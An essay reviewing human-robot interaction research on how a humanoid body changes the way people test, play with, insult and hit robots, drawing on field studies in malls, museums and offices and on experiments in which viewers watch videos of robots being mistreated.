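# How a human-like body changes the way people test robots and judge their risk

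## What counts as a humanoid robot, and what it should be compared with

A humanoid robot has a body that resembles a human's, usually with a head, a torso and arms, and sometimes with legs. An android is a humanoid with skin, hair and a lifelike face, built to look like a real person. The engineering case for the human shape is that doors, stairs, furniture and tools already fit human bodies. Researchers in human-robot interaction, the field that studies how people deal with robots, have asked whether the shape also changes how people treat the machine. They have looked at whether people probe a humanoid's limits, hit it, credit it with intentions or fear it more readily than they would with a chatbot, a smart speaker or a robot on wheels. The answer depends a good deal on which of these they compare it with.

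Suppose a child asks what three quarters of 64 is. One language model could supply the answer, 48, to four different products. A text chatbot shows it on a screen, and a smart speaker says it aloud from the kitchen counter. A wheeled robot rolls over to deliver it and may block the hallway. A humanoid walks up, turns its head toward the child, lifts a hand and says the answer, but if it loses its balance, a heavy machine falls next to the child. Some products already work roughly this way. The Futurist, an $89,000 humanoid that walked down Fifth Avenue in New York on December 3, 2026, has ChatGPT built in, and its maker pitches it first as a parenting aide that can help with homework, according to Japan Today's *Humanoid AI robot seeks to win over skeptical New Yorkers*.

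If the child is warier of the humanoid than of the speaker, the human shape is only one possible explanation. The humanoid is also bigger, it moves, and it can knock things over.

The word "humanoid" covers quite different machines. In *Humanoid Factors*, Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026) reserve the full sense of the word for a robot with a torso, sensors in a head and neck, two arms that can work together, two walking legs, and hands that can turn an object within the grip. A realistic face is optional, as long as people can read the robot's posture and gaze. They sort partial cases into an upper body on a fixed base, an upper body on wheels, and a walking robot without dexterous hands. They ask researchers who use one of these to say so and to state how far the results generalise. Much of the older literature would need such a statement. Its most commonly used robots include Pepper,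 a SoftBank robot with a human-like upper body on a wheeled base, and Nao, which walks on two legs but is under 60 centimetres tall, so findings about it may not hold for a robot of adult height.

### Five properties that studies often mix

Having a body, being in the room, looking human, behaving like a human and being able to move with force are different properties, and machines combine them in many ways.

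Embodiment, or having a body, is the loosest of the five. *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* (Deng, Mutlu and Matarić, 2019), a long review of the field, lists six notions of it. The most permissive requires only that the system and its surroundings can each affect the other's state. A smart speaker would qualify, since it both picks up and produces sound. For robots that deal with people, the review adds a social notion, in which postures, arm movements and facial expressions carry information between them. A cartoon figure on a monitor has a good deal of this social embodiment, even though it has almost no physical interaction with the room.

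Physical presence means being in the same room as the person, whatever kind of body the device has. A smart speaker in the room is physically present even though its body is little more than a casing, while a humanoid shown on video is not.

Robots can look human to different degrees. Deng and his co-authors describe a robot's appearance by what it imitates (a person, a cat, a car) and how abstractly it does so. Robots that imitate people can range from a rounded figure with a few human features to a near-replica of a human face. Each feature also affects what people expect of the robot. For example, people are more likely to expect speech from a humanoid with a moving mouth than from a cat-like robot with a moulded mouth.

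A human-like body is neither necessary nor sufficient for human-like behavior. Language models can converse like people without a body, and a humanoid robot can stand in a shop window and do nothing.

A robot is physically hazardous because it can move with force, and this ability has no necessary connection with the other four. An industrial arm can break a bone without resembling a person. Pepper does resemble one, but Deng and colleagues count it among the robots built for interaction, which lack traditional robotic functions such as handling heavy objects.

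| | Has a body | Is in the room | Looks human | Behaves like a human | Can move with force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text chatbot | No | No | No | In its wording | No |
| Smart speaker | A casing only | Yes | No | In wording and voice | No |
| Talking wheeled robot | Yes | Yes | No | In wording and voice | Usually some |
| Humanoid on a screen | A depicted one | No | Yes | Often | No |
| Full-size walking humanoid | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often | Yes |

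The top and bottom rows differ in every column. If a study compares them and finds more fear, or more kicking, with the humanoid, the effect is real for humanoids as people encounter them, but the study can't show which difference caused it. The cause matters in practice because a manufacturer can change a robot's face far more easily than its mass.

### Human-likeness in the machine and in the observer

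The word "anthropomorphism" also causes confusion, because some researchers use it for the robot's shape and others for what goes on in the person looking at it. *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (Axelsson and Shevlin, 2026) cites a scoping review of 57 studies from 2000 to 2020 that found seven different definitions, though the most common practice was to give none.

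To fix this, they divide the idea by who is responsible for it. Anthropomorphism is the user's act of perceiving human qualities in a robot. Anthropomimesis is the developer's act of designing human-like features into it, deliberately or not. These features may be aesthetic, such as a face or torso; behavioural, such as taking turns in conversation; or substantive, such as joints and muscle-like actuators that copy the body's inner workings. Human-likeness is the resulting resemblance, a property of the robot that anyone could check against a list of features, such as a nose or eyelashes.

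A system can be human-like without people anthropomorphising it much, and vice versa. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, matched keywords and echoed them back in the manner of a therapist. Shevlin classes it as only weakly human-like, and people can anthropomorphise systems that are even less so. Axelsson and Shevlin expect that adding many human features to an obviously artificial machine can sometimes make it look fake and reduce anthropomorphism.

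Axelsson and Shevlin themselves raise the objection that if design features cause the perception, designers have little use for two words. They answer that a designer who wants a particular effect has to know which cue produces it, and that when a human-like robot contributes to some harm, someone will have to ask whether the design encouraged the user's mistake. The distinction also matters to experimenters, because if they measure how human-like a robot's design is with a questionnaire about how human it seems, they are guaranteed to find that human-like robots seem human. Existing tools don't cleanly separate design from perception. The ABOT database, a catalogue of robots, records physical features such as noses and eyelashes but uses them to predict how human people will find a robot.

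Liu and colleagues make the common claim that human-like appearance and motion lead people to attribute intent, understanding and social competence to humanoids, so that people stop treating them as tools. This may well be right, but it is an empirical claim about observers, which a description of the robot's body cannot settle.

People behave socially even toward machines without a humanlike body. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his collaborators at Stanford proposed that computers are social actors, meaning that people apply social rules such as politeness to computers without much thought, even though they know the machines have no feelings. In one of their experiments, which used ordinary desktop computers, people rated a tutoring program more favorably when they entered the rating on the computer that had run it than when they used another computer. People's social response to a chatbot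 is therefore already substantial, and the useful question about humanoids is how much the body adds to it.

The uncanny valley is a hypothesis about one effect a human-like body might have. The roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested in 1970 that people's affinity for a machine grows as it becomes more human-like, drops sharply when the likeness is close but imperfect, and recovers for a machine that passes for a healthy person. He offered this curve as a conjecture, without data. Axelsson and Shevlin place today's humanoids before the drop, since nobody mistakes them for people. The Futurist, for example, has digital eyes and no mouth. The hypothesis is also about affinity rather than perceived risk, and a person can find a robot creepy without believing it will hurt anyone.

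### Three comparisons and their limits

Researchers who want to know what a humanoid body does have mostly used one of three comparisons.

One comparison is between a humanoid and another robot, such as a machine-like one that does the same job. Both have bodies and are present, so a difference in how people respond suggests that appearance is the cause. Experimenters can test small details this way. One study that Deng and colleagues cite found that changing the colour of a robot's lips affected how people perceived it. But appearance is hard to isolate, because changing one part of a robot can change others. Adding a head changes the robot's height and the position of its cameras, and makes it appear to look in a particular direction. Even gaze alone is hard to compare, because one robot can move its eyes while another has to turn its whole head, and nobody knows whether results from one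 apply to the other. Since both machines are robots, this comparison also can't show whether people would treat either of them differently from a chatbot.

Another design compares the same robot in the room and on a screen, for example Nao on a table and Nao drawn on a monitor. It is the tidiest of the designs because looks and software stay fixed while presence varies. In an experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues (2011), described in the review by Deng and colleagues, a robot asked people to move stacks of books and then to throw books in the trash. More people complied when the robot was physically there than when it was virtual. This is good evidence about presence but weak evidence about human shape, because a robot dog might gain just as much from being in the room. The design also leaves out whatever a screen cannot offer, especially touch.

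The third comparison, a robot against a speaker or a text system, comes closest to what a person choosing between products would want to know. But it also changes the most things at once, as when researchers ask whether people trust Pepper or Amazon's voice assistant Alexa more. Some recent studies reduce this problem by keeping the software the same. *Botson* (2026) ran the same model, GPT-4o, as a voice-only agent and inside a low-cost social robot. Participants rated the voice-only agent more helpful, with an average score of 4.33 against 2.83 for the robot. When asked which they trusted more to give correct or useful answers, they averaged exactly 3.00 on a five-point scale, where 3 means no preference. However, the voice-only agent had a more natural voice, which participants mentioned themselves, so the difference in helpfulness may have nothing to do with the body.

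A similar pattern appears when the body exists only on a screen. *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) compared voice-only agents with virtual humans running the same models. On ten-point scales, people trusted the voice-only versions slightly more (7.5 against 7.05) and rated them as more effective (8.15 against 7.2). Individual ratings varied by about one and a half points around those averages, so the trust gap in particular is small. *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics* (2025) had people talk about themselves to a human, a robot and a disembodied agent. What they said to each was similar in meaning, well above chance, when compared using language models. Earlier work had reported changes in the sound of people's voices, so the body may affect how people speak more than what they disclose.

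None of these results supports the idea that a body automatically wins people over. But these studies measured helpfulness, trust in an answer and choice of words, which are quite different from poking a robot to see what it does or stepping back from it. A body could strongly affect those behaviours even if it adds nothing to a homework answer.

A cleaner experiment would run the same model with the same voice on a speaker, a wheeled robot and a humanoid, and show the humanoid both live and on a screen. Researchers could then estimate the effect of shape by comparing the wheeled robot with the humanoid, and the effect of presence by comparing the live humanoid with the one on screen. Such studies are rare, presumably because they are expensive.

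### From the screen to the room

Many studies of humanoids show people photographs, videos or simulations instead of a physical robot, because these cost less and reach more people. The results may not transfer to physical robots. Someone watching a video is in no danger from the robot and cannot shove it, and whoever made the video chose the angle and kept the take that worked. The 2019 review summarises Mutlu's argument that virtual characters and physical robots put people in different frames of mind. On this account, a virtual character draws users into its own world, where they can safely have feelings, while a physical robot stands in the users' world, where it looks like an independent agent with its own goals and its actions concern them directly.

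The same review contains the largest tally of experiments comparing physically present robots with virtual or otherwise weaker bodies. Deng and colleagues classified 65 experiments published between 2003 and 2017 by whether the physical robot did better on people's perceptions, task performance, or both.

| Outcome for the physical robot | Share of 65 experiments |
|---|---|
| Solely positive | 63.1% |
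| Mixed, mostly positive | 15.4% |
| Neutral | 15.4% |
| Mixed, mostly negative | 1.5% |
| Solely negative | 4.6% |

For perceptions, 43 of 57 experiments favoured the physical robot, 7 were neutral and 7 went the other way. For task performance the count was 37 positive, 12 neutral and 3 negative. (The review gives 57 as the total here as well, but its own counts add up to 52, and 52 is the base that yields its figure of 71 per cent.)

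This is weaker evidence for presence than it seems. The tally counts studies and ignores the size of the effects, so a tiny difference counts as much as a large one. The experiments were small, with fewer than 30 participants in 24 of them and more than 60 in only 17. Most were short laboratory sessions, where first impressions matter more than they would after a month of living with the robot. How much people liked a robot also did not always match how they behaved towards it. In one experiment, people chose the physical robot over its virtual twin more often and found it less annoying, but their ratings of the two did not reflect that preference.

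The review is also limited to socially interactive robots, which it defines as robots that do their job through social contact, without physical work. This limit matters more for questions of danger and abuse, because the evidence mostly leaves out the ability to move with force, the most hazardous item in the list of five. The favourable outcomes are things like rapport, compliance and enjoyment, so the "63 per cent positive" figure does not show that people feel safer around robots with bodies.

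*Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?*, a meta-analysis presented by Esterwood, Guan and colleagues in March 2025, combined 34 studies that compared a physical robot with a non-physical version of the same type of robot, on a screen or in virtual reality. It found no statistically significant relationship between the robot's format and anthropomorphism, social presence (the sense of being with a real social actor) or engagement. The correlations, where 0 means no relationship, were −0.015 for anthropomorphism, −0.12 for social presence and −0.19 for engagement.

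Esterwood and colleagues conclude that depicted robots are viable stand-ins. Their anthropomorphism result gives this some support, but the other two results give it much less. The 95 per cent interval for engagement runs from −0.41 to 0.04, so the effect could be zero or fairly large, and all three estimates have the same sign. The studies also disagreed far more than chance would produce, and between 64 and 79 per cent of the variation reflected real differences among them. When experiments differ this much, their average can be near zero even if presence matters a lot in some settings and not in others. Esterwood and colleagues recommend looking for those settings.

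An earlier meta-analysis by Roesler and colleagues (2022) separated depicted robots from physical ones, and subjective outcomes, which people report on questionnaires, from objective ones, which researchers observe in people's behaviour. According to Esterwood and colleagues' summary, physical robots had stronger effects on the objective measures but not on the subjective ones. The 2025 analysis did not reproduce the behavioural difference for engagement, but only five of its studies measured engagement objectively, and the interval around their average (−0.61 to 0.26) is too wide to overturn the earlier finding.

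The two analyses agree on questionnaires but do not settle the question of behaviour. If people watch a clip of a humanoid and rate how human it seems, their ratings are probably a fair guide to how they would rate it in person. The ratings are less useful for predicting whether people would stand closer to the robot, obey it or push it over, because Roesler and colleagues found that a live robot made a difference to behaviour.

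### Where people now meet humanoids

Until recently, most people could see a humanoid only on a screen or in a laboratory, and that is still nearly true in much of the world. Novinky's *Kdo venčil koho?*, a Czech report from November 2026 on a humanoid out with dogs in Miami, notes that such robots are rarely visible in ordinary public places outside China. In New York they still attract attention. Liu's *General-purpose pop-up robot store opens in New York, featuring Chinese makers* (2026) reported that a pop-up shop for general-purpose robots drew crowds in SoHo in June. In October, CBS News' *Video shows humanoid AI robot roaming NYC streets* (2026) described pedestrians in Manhattan stopping to look at one. The company behind the Futurist had sold around a dozen full-size units by early December.

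In China, robot shops are already opening in malls and shopping streets, where customers can try the machines and buy them (Yin, Zhang and Li, *China's robot store boom brings robots closer to consumers*, 2026). One company is placing 100 humanoids in 100 cookware stores to greet shoppers and recommend pans, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robots as your new cookware shopping buddy* (2026). Thousands of humanoids and other robots worked in tourism, retail and similar services over the National Day holiday in the first week of October, by an estimate in China Daily's *Robots wow travelers over weeklong holiday* (2026). More than 300 of them, from the Shanghai company AgiBot, were at one theme park in Guangdong, which bought them for permanent use. They poured tea, gave tours and played table tennis. An AgiBot executive said that simple games such as rock-paper-scissors interested visitors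 more than some technically harder demonstrations.

These meetings differ from a laboratory session in ways that could change behaviour in either direction. Visitors come in groups and the robot is there to amuse them, but an employee is usually close by. At first the park needed about one employee for every three robots. AgiBot wants to reach one for every ten, and eventually one for every twenty. Visitors will then often be with a robot without an employee nearby.

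## How people test what a robot can do

Many people who stop at a robot in a public place want to find out what it can do or how it will respond, not to get a task done. They ask the way to a restroom they don't intend to visit, wave a hand in front of the robot's eyes or give it a sum, and then watch what happens. Researchers have recorded this testing behaviour with small humanoids and androids since at least 2009, but they have rarely checked whether people would have treated a chatbot or a speaker the same way.

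### Telling tests from use, play and mistreatment

Whether an act is a test depends on the person's purpose, which an observer usually has to guess. For six days in 2023, visitors to the Mercedes-Benz museum in Germany could talk to Andrea, a seated android running ChatGPT. In *Conversations with Andrea*, Heisler and Becker-Asano (2025) sorted the visitors' requests and could not always tell a test from ordinary use. A visitor who asked about the museum might have wanted the answer, or might have known it already and been checking whether Andrea could answer correctly.

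People who play with a robot want amusement more than information, but many playful acts provide both. Some visitors asked Andrea for a joke. Heisler and Becker-Asano read this as a wish for entertainment, though someone who has never spoken to an android may also wonder whether it can tell one. The question in the title of *Alexa, Do You Want to Build a Snowman?*, a study of playful requests to voice assistants, is closer to pure play. People who ask it don't expect Alexa to build one, but they still learn whether it has a funny answer.

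Mistreatment means insulting, obstructing or striking a robot in ways that resemble aggression between people, but a curious person can do some of these things too. In *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment*, Blair, Gregory and Foster (2025) describe a visitor to a British church who tried to roll their robot's head. The visitor may only have wanted to see how far it would turn, but outside pressure can damage the motors that hold the head in place, so this may have been both a test and mistreatment. Children also give curiosity as one of their reasons for hitting robots. A shove, like the one a man gave a robot in a Russian shop, can be a check of its balance or an act of hostility.

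### Experimenters in an Osaka mall

The most careful count of testers comes from Koike, Okafuji and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives You to Interact?* They placed Sota, a 27-centimetre tabletop humanoid with a head, torso and two arms, next to the map on the ground floor of a shopping mall in Osaka. Sota greeted people who came near, invited questions, and answered using OpenAI's GPT-4o and a database of the mall's shops. A screen beside it showed the route.

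Over two days the researchers recorded 17 hours of video. They counted an interaction whenever visitors stopped to look at Sota, even if nobody spoke. There were 232 interactions involving 565 people, and the researchers estimated that 126 of these people were preschoolers. Someone talked to the robot in 163 of the interactions.

Koike and colleagues identified four motives from the video, and a group could have more than one. About 28 per cent of the groups wanted directions. About three in ten were "experimenters", who wanted to see how well Sota did its job, and 37 per cent were curious about the robot itself. In 12 per cent, an adult used the encounter to teach a child something, such as how to say hello.

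Experimenters often watched from a distance before coming closer. They then asked for directions to several places, or asked a question that Sota could not possibly answer, such as "Where is my boss?" Many interrupted the robot as soon as it started to give directions, or walked off in the opposite direction.

The figure of three in ten uses a fairly narrow definition of a tester. Koike and colleagues put people in the curious group if they chatted with Sota, for example by asking its name, instead of testing it as a receptionist. Some of those people were presumably also checking whether it would answer. However, more than half of the curious groups never spoke to it, so they can't have tested its conversation.

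The motives are also the researchers' interpretation, since nobody interviewed the visitors. Two coders agreed well on the tenth of the data they both coded (a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), but both could still have misread a visitor's motive. For example, Sota gave incorrect directions 18 times, and a shopper who noticed the mistake and walked the other way would have looked much like someone experimenting with the robot.

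Most of this testing was good-natured. When Sota gave an error and apologized, one group laughed and told it that it must be tired. A few people were abusive. One told the robot to go to hell, and another raised a middle finger when it failed to respond. The abusive people came from the experimenting and curious groups, so testing and mistreatment can occur in the same encounter. A researcher stood nearby throughout, which may have restrained people.

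Koike and colleagues suspect that a different body would have changed the results. Sota looks like a cute toy, which they think may have encouraged play and teasing, though probably not among people who just wanted directions. They add that shoppers may have had time to spare, and that Japanese norms of quiet behaviour in public may have held people back. They used only one robot, so the study can't show how much of the testing was due to Sota's human shape.

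### Why the rates vary so much

Other field studies have produced much higher figures, partly because the researchers counted differently. For *Directions Robot*, Bohus, Saw and Horvitz (2014) stood a Nao on a table opposite the elevators in a Microsoft building, where it gave directions to offices and meeting rooms. In one week, people asked it for directions in 138 interactions, and the researchers judged that only 23 per cent of these came from a real need.

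That leaves 77 per cent as tests, but Bohus and colleagues deliberately kept the count of real needs low. They marked an interaction as a test if it showed any sign of testing, such as the person staying put after getting directions or asking for a well-known place like the cafeteria. An employee who really needed directions to the cafeteria could easily have been counted as a tester. The share of tests falls to about 45 per cent when measured against the 235 properly started interactions the robot had that week.

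The Osaka figure changes in the same way. Experimenters made up three in ten of the groups that stopped, but if nearly all of them spoke to Sota, they made up more than four in ten of the groups that spoke to it.

In a later study of the same system, *Are You Messing with Me?*, Andrist, Bohus and colleagues (2016) asked an annotator a different question, whether the person could have sincerely had the same exchange with a human receptionist. The annotator judged that people were playing or testing in 81 per cent of 71 interactions, and in 65 per cent of a second set of 93. Both figures combine play with testing, so they overstate how often people were testing.

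Asking people whether they are testing a robot doesn't solve the problem. Andrist and colleagues had the robot ask some users whether they were just testing its abilities. It asked 28 times, and in 15 cases the annotator thought the person didn't really need directions. Four of those 15 people admitted they were testing the robot, six insisted that they did need directions, and five left. Some of the six were smiling, laughing or still filming the robot. The question also annoyed people who really were lost, one of whom told the robot it was wasting their time.

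The interviews about Andrea may therefore underestimate how many people were testing the android. Of the 28 interviewees who had interacted with it, five said they wanted to test its answers, while 16 mentioned curiosity or intrigue. Some of the curious may have been testing it without describing it that way. The logs don't give a clear count either. Of the 4,436 requests Heisler and Becker-Asano collected, only 54 were in the cluster they labelled "skill", which was mostly arithmetic, but questions such as "Can you see me?" ended up in other clusters.

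Stricter criteria give lower rates. In earlier work cited by Andrist and colleagues, Makatchev and Simmons looked for "display questions", which people ask to check what the robot knows. They found that 16.7 per cent of users answered a robot receptionist's question with a display question.

Off-topic questions are an even less precise measure of how people test a robot. For *An in-the-wild study to find type of questions people ask*, Raza, Vitale and colleagues (2022) brought Pepper robots to an open day at the University of Technology Sydney. They recorded 179 questions from 85 people, and only 8.4 per cent were about the university or how to get around it. People asked for Pepper's name, age and favourite colour, gave it sums to do, and asked whether it believed in God. At the end of one tour, the guide told the 13 visitors to ask the robot any remaining questions, and only two asked about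 the university.

In Raza and colleagues' study, 38 people asked one question and left, half of them despite getting a correct answer. The researchers believe these people wanted to test the technology and needed only one question. This is plausible, but 11 of the 38 questions were conversational openers such as "How are you?", and people were queuing for a turn. The researchers had also invited visitors to ask anything they liked, so asking about the meaning of life was within the task. They expect that a robot at a hospital reception or a visa counter would get mostly practical questions. This seems right, and it means that the rate of testing depends at least as much on the setting as on the robot.

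### Tests that need a face or a body

Field evidence is stronger on how people test humanoids than on how often they do. One of the oldest cases involves Geminoid HI-1, an android copy of its creator, the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro. According to Ars Electronica's *Geminoid Research Collaboration*, a remote operator controlled the android in an exhibition space and a café at the 2009 Ars Electronica Festival in Linz, Austria. In Heisler and Becker-Asano's summary of the café study, the android either looked at a laptop, looked up at passers-by, or acted under an operator's control.

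According to *An android in the field*, an early report on observations of Geminoid HI-1, almost half the people observed took the robot for a human. Those who recognised it as a robot mostly showed interest and explored what it could do. Koike and colleagues describe some of the tests reported by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and her co-authors, in which people waved in front of the robot's face, raised their eyebrows in an exaggerated way, or grimaced to see how it would react.

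A very lifelike appearance could therefore reduce testing, because someone who thinks the android is a man with a laptop has no reason to grimace at it. The café study also found that people recognised the android as a robot more easily when it made more eye contact, so its behaviour affected how many people had a reason to test it. Teleoperation makes the result harder to interpret, because a visitor who got a good answer may have learned more about the hidden operator than about the machine.

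People can test a robot through gestures and touch, which they can't do with a text chatbot. At the Sydney open day, visitors asked Pepper for a handshake six times, and others wanted a high five or a dance. The robot in the British church was a Furhat, a tabletop head with a projected face, and Blair and colleagues saw many children and adults touch its face or head. Some visitors also tapped or picked up its microphone, apparently taking it for a button, so they were probably trying to operate the robot more than test it.

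Blair and colleagues worked from field notes and give no rates. They also describe a group whose questions drifted further off-topic until the robot ended the conversation. One of the group then called it "a whore". The group may have been testing what the robot would tolerate with their questions, but the insult was plainly mistreatment.

In *First impressions of a humanoid social robot with natural language capabilities*, Herath, Busby Grant and colleagues (2025) collected comments from 88 people who talked to a Pepper running ChatGPT at an Australian innovation festival. People commented on its body and movements, and on what they expected from the rituals of conversation. The body gave people more to notice. But according to Inspenet's *Humanoid robot with ChatGPT put human social reaction to the test*, visitors met Pepper in a transparent booth for semi-structured conversations, so they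 had less freedom to improvise than shoppers in a mall. Herath and colleagues report themes in the comments, not how often people tested the robot.

None of these robots was an adult-sized walking humanoid. Sota and Nao stood on tables, Andrea and Geminoid sat, Furhat was only a head, and Pepper is about 1.2 metres tall and has wheels. People might be more careful with a walking robot their own size, but they might also be most interested in testing its balance.

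### People test chatbots too

People also test systems that have no body. *Interrogating AI* (2024), a study of Reddit posts about ChatGPT, describes users exploring what it could do and where its limits were. These posts can show that people test chatbots, but not how often, because people are more likely to post about a surprising exchange than a routine one.

*All Work and No Play?* (Liao, Hussain and colleagues, 2018) cites similar behaviour with other systems. Visitors to a German museum asked Max, a virtual human on a screen, unrealistic questions to test its intelligence. Luger and Sellen, who studied everyday use of conversational assistants, described play as a "point of entry", with people asking random questions and looking for funny answers to explore the system.

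Liao and colleagues studied a workplace text chatbot with no face or voice that answered questions about the company for 377 new employees over six weeks. About 36 per cent of the logged interactions were social conversation rather than requests for information. Social conversation includes greetings and small talk, so this figure doesn't measure how often employees tested the chatbot.

United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* reports that games and role play account for 0.4 per cent of ChatGPT messages. This figure doesn't measure how often people test the chatbot, since someone who gives it a sum to see whether it answers correctly is testing it without playing a game.

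| System | What was counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sota in a mall (Koike and colleagues) | Groups that stopped and seemed to be testing | About 30% |
| Nao in an office building (Bohus and colleagues) | Interactions with a directions question but no clear need | 77% |
| Andrea in a museum (Heisler and Becker-Asano) | Interviewed users who said they wanted to test its answers | 18% |
| Company text chatbot (Liao and colleagues) | Logged interactions that were social conversation | 36% |
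| ChatGPT (United Nations University) | Messages involving games or role play | 0.4% |

The rows of this table can't be ranked against each other, because the first three count groups, interactions and people, while the last two count exchanges that may have nothing to do with testing. A regular ChatGPT user may have tested it heavily in the first week and then sent thousands of ordinary messages, which would make testing look rare even if every user had done it. No study appears to have compared how often people test a humanoid and a disembodied system in the same setting.

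### Total tests and tests per encounter

Even if someone ran that study, the answer could depend on the denominator they chose. Suppose a mall puts a smart speaker at its entrance one day and a humanoid running the same software the next. A thousand people walk past each day, and nobody tests either machine more than once.

| | Smart speaker | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| People who walk past | 1,000 | 1,000 |
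| People who stop | 20 | 200 |
| People who test it | 10 | 60 |
| Tests per encounter | 50% | 30% |
| Tests per passer-by | 1% | 6% |

In this invented example, the humanoid gets six times as many tests in total, but each encounter is less likely to include one. The mall needs the total to decide how many staff to put nearby.

Tests per passer-by is a better measure of the body's effect on people's behaviour than tests per encounter. Comparing tests per encounter is biased because the few people who stop at a speaker may be unusually keen on gadgets, while the humanoid also attracts people who just want to look. The thousand people who walk past on each day are more alike. Tests per passer-by also includes the body's power to make people stop, which may be most of its effect. The studies of Sota and Nao counted interactions, not everyone who walked past, so this figure can't be calculated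 from their data.

Groups complicate the count further. If four friends take turns asking a robot silly questions, a researcher could record either one encounter that includes a test or four such encounters. In the Microsoft building, 57 per cent of interactions in the second week involved two or more people. Outside a campus restaurant, groups also interacted with a Pepper robot more than individuals did, according to *Together We can Figure It out*.

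An audience can also discourage people from trying a robot, a problem they don't have when alone with a chatbot. One visitor to the British church was happy to talk to ChatGPT on a phone but did not want others to see them using "AI in public". Seven of the 14 interviewees who had not interacted with Andrea said there were too many people around.

If ChatGPT handles 2.5 billion messages a day and 0.4 per cent of them are about games and role play, that is ten million such messages a day. Humanoid robots are still too rare for tests of them to come close to that number, however often people test each one.

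### Is it just novelty?

Most people in these studies had probably never spoken to a humanoid. Andrist and colleagues think much of the playfulness they saw was likely due to the novelty of a humanoid in a public space and may diminish as robots spread. Raza and colleagues likewise call their finding a "snapshot in time".

If novelty explains the testing, people should test an equally unfamiliar robot without a human shape about as much. Yang, Mok and colleagues (2015) used one suitable robot in *Experiences Developing Socially Acceptable Interactions for a Robotic Trash Barrel*, in which hidden operators drove a trash barrel on a robotic base around busy public places. But they wanted to learn how such a robot should behave to be socially acceptable, and did not compare how often people tested it with how often people tested a humanoid.

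If novelty explains the testing, people should also test a robot less as they get used to it. The fall from 81 to 65 per cent in the Microsoft building is only weak evidence of this. The two figures come from different sets of interactions, and in the second set the robot had started asking some people whether they were testing it. Visitors also kept arriving, so the robot was still new to some users after the staff had got used to it.

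An earlier robot receptionist, which researchers observed for weeks, received a much higher share of questions seeking information, about 40 to 50 per cent. Raza and colleagues suggest that repeated contact may explain the gap, as regular users may have got over their curiosity. But the earlier researchers counted questions about the weather and the time as information-seeking, and Raza and colleagues did not. That difference could account for some of the gap, as could the receptionist's body, which had no arms and showed its face on a monitor.

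Studies that follow the same people over time are scarce and small. *Exploring LLM-powered multi-session human-robot interactions with university students* (2025) examined how thirteen students perceived a humanoid running a language model over four weekly sessions, and whether they would adopt one. To separate the effect of novelty from the effect of shape, researchers would have to count tests by the same people over months, with a humanoid in one place and a speaker or wheeled robot in another.

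My guess would be that novelty explains a large part of the testing, but this would not make the testing unimportant.

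## Why people insult, obstruct and hit robots

Some people who meet a robot go beyond testing it and swear at it, block its way or hit it. A human-like body could make this abuse rarer, because most people would hesitate to kick something that reminds them of a child. It could also make abuse more common, because a human-like robot may seem able to notice an insult. People rarely try to humiliate a vending machine, which does not.

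According to the protection hypothesis, people sympathize with a robot that resembles a person, so they treat it more gently and object when others don't. According to the invitation hypothesis, the resemblance attracts aggression because it gives people someone to bully. A bully wants to hurt or intimidate, which makes little sense unless the target seems to have a mind. In *Pay Them No Mind*, Keijsers, Bartneck and Eyssel (2021) call it a paradox that seeing a mind in a robot both gives people more reason to treat it decently and makes it possible to bully it.

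Both hypotheses could be true at once. A human-like body might make most visitors gentler but a few crueller, and those few could still break the robot.

Explanations of why people abuse robots are hard to test. Bartneck and Keijsers (2020) point out in *The morality of abusing a robot* that ethics boards may object to experiments in which people abuse robots, that participants behave well when they know they are being studied, and that advanced robots cost too much to break. Researchers therefore either use a mild substitute for abuse, such as cutting a robot's power supply, or show people videos of abuse and ask what they think. Video studies measure the judgements of onlookers, who may behave quite differently with a robot in front of them.

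### How onlookers judge mistreatment

The protection hypothesis has the strongest support among onlookers. In an experiment described in *Feeling with a robot*, participants watched 30-second clips of people shouting at robots or pushing them. The robots ranged from a vacuum cleaner to an adult-sized android. Participants felt sorrier for the human-looking robots than for the machine-like ones.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) used more recent robots in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*. They showed each of 201 people one of three videos, about 35 seconds long, in which people mistreated a spider-like robot, a two-legged robot or a humanoid, the Unitree G1. Participants then rated their own anger and guilt, while software scanned their faces for angry expressions through a webcam.

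| | Spider | Two-legged robot | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people did to it | Broke off its legs one by one | Kicked and pushed it over | Struck, shoved and taunted it |
| How human it seemed | 2.01 | 2.52 | 2.76 |
| Viewers' self-reported anger | 3.04 | 4.19 | 4.12 |
| Viewers' self-reported guilt | 2.70 | 3.46 | 3.15 |
| Brief angry expressions per viewer | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.06 |

Viewers reported about one point more anger over the two-legged robot and the humanoid than over the spider. They reported no more anger over the humanoid than over the two-legged robot, and showed far fewer angry expressions. They also reported more guilt over the humanoid than over the spider, but that difference is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.13 to 1.04. If a human-like body protects a robot by making onlookers angry, two legs seem to have had as much effect here as a whole human-like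 body. However, viewers did not see the humanoid as significantly more human than the two-legged robot, so this was a weak test of what the extra human features add.

A bigger problem is that the people in the videos did different things to each robot. *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (2026), a follow-up that seems to draw on the same participants, adds that the people who kicked the two-legged robot and the humanoid were laughing. The spider had legs pulled off, which does more damage than kicking, but the laughter looks more like bullying. Viewers could also take the spider video for an engineering test, and one called it "excellent training" for coping with damage. The extra anger may therefore have been a response to the laughter, the kicking or the robot's shape.

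Bartneck and Keijsers avoided this problem by using two video versions of the same attack. The studio Corridor Digital had filmed a group of people tormenting a man, then used his recorded movements to animate a computer-generated humanoid robot in his place. The researchers showed 14 clips of the abuse to 127 people, 59 of whom saw the human victim and 68 the robot, and asked them to rate how acceptable each act was on a scale from "forbidden" to "required". The ratings did not differ significantly between the two victims.

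Two other clips showed the victim fighting back. Participants judged this more harshly when the robot did it, mainly because they saw the robot's response as more abusive than the man's. They apparently objected to attacks on the robot but did not think it had the same right as the man to defend itself.

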